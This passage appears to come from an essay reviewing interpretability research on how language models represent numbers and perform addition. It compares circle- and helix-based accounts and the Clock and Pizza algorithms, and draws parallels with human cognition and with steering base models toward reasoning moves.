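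But the level of description can't explain the whole disagreement. Circles don't capture the features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that respond to leading digits. The accounts also differ over whether the rules contribute independently or build on each other in stages, which experiments can decide. The Clock and the Pizza behave differently when researchers remove circles, so an abstract description of both leaves out how each one fails.

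*Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that wave-like representations of numbers appear across language models, but that models with similar representations can learn fundamentally different functions. In small models trained from scratch on addition, the way the text is split into tokens determines whether the waves appear. When the model has to give the sum as a single token, more than one strategy works, and which representation emerges depends randomly on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights in training. So finding circles in a model is not enough to show that it uses the Clock. Kantamneni and Tegmark's case is stronger because they also tested whether the helix affected the answer, but their account is missing the step that would distinguish the Clock from its alternatives.

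### How far people are a precedent

Khandelwal and Pavlick connect their results to an old debate about human thought. One side holds that abstract abilities such as language and logic depend on rules that combine parts into wholes. The other notes that people often depart from logic and concludes that they must also rely on something else. Language models are relevant to this debate because they can write code and fluent text without such rules built in. Khandelwal and Pavlick cite Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025), who compare human cognition with neural networks, to support the view that human behaviour is sometimes systematic and sometimes heuristic.

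Kantamneni and Tegmark compare the circles in a model to decimal digits, which let people add more accurately than they could with a slide rule, where every number is a position along a line. The comparison explains why a precise method might help, but it doesn't suggest that people add with circles.

Queloz and Beckmann accept that human minds are polyphonic too. They mention theories that divide the mind into many agents or into fast and slow systems. They also mention degeneracy, the neuroscience term for different structures being able to do the same job, so that an ability can survive when one route fails. Backup heads in GPT-2 take over in a similar way. People presumably have a mixture of mechanisms as well, so finding one in a model is no reason to think that the model reasons badly.

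The difference, in their view, is coordination. Someone who half remembers Kepler's laws of planetary motion can work on paper, try to predict a planet's position, and revise until everything is consistent. People learn to do this well enough that their explanations are usually a good sign of what they can do. That inference fails for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which describes carrying the 1 when it explains addition but adds by a different method.

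Some of this coordination can come from outside the original model. Queloz and Beckmann cite Venhoff and colleagues (2026), who compared a model trained to write out its reasoning with the base model it came from. The base model already had the internal signatures of moves such as planning, checking and backtracking. When a simple classifier selected the next move and steered the base model towards it, most of the gap between the two models closed. That experiment concerned written reasoning, where a model can change course between tokens, which is not possible within a single forward pass.
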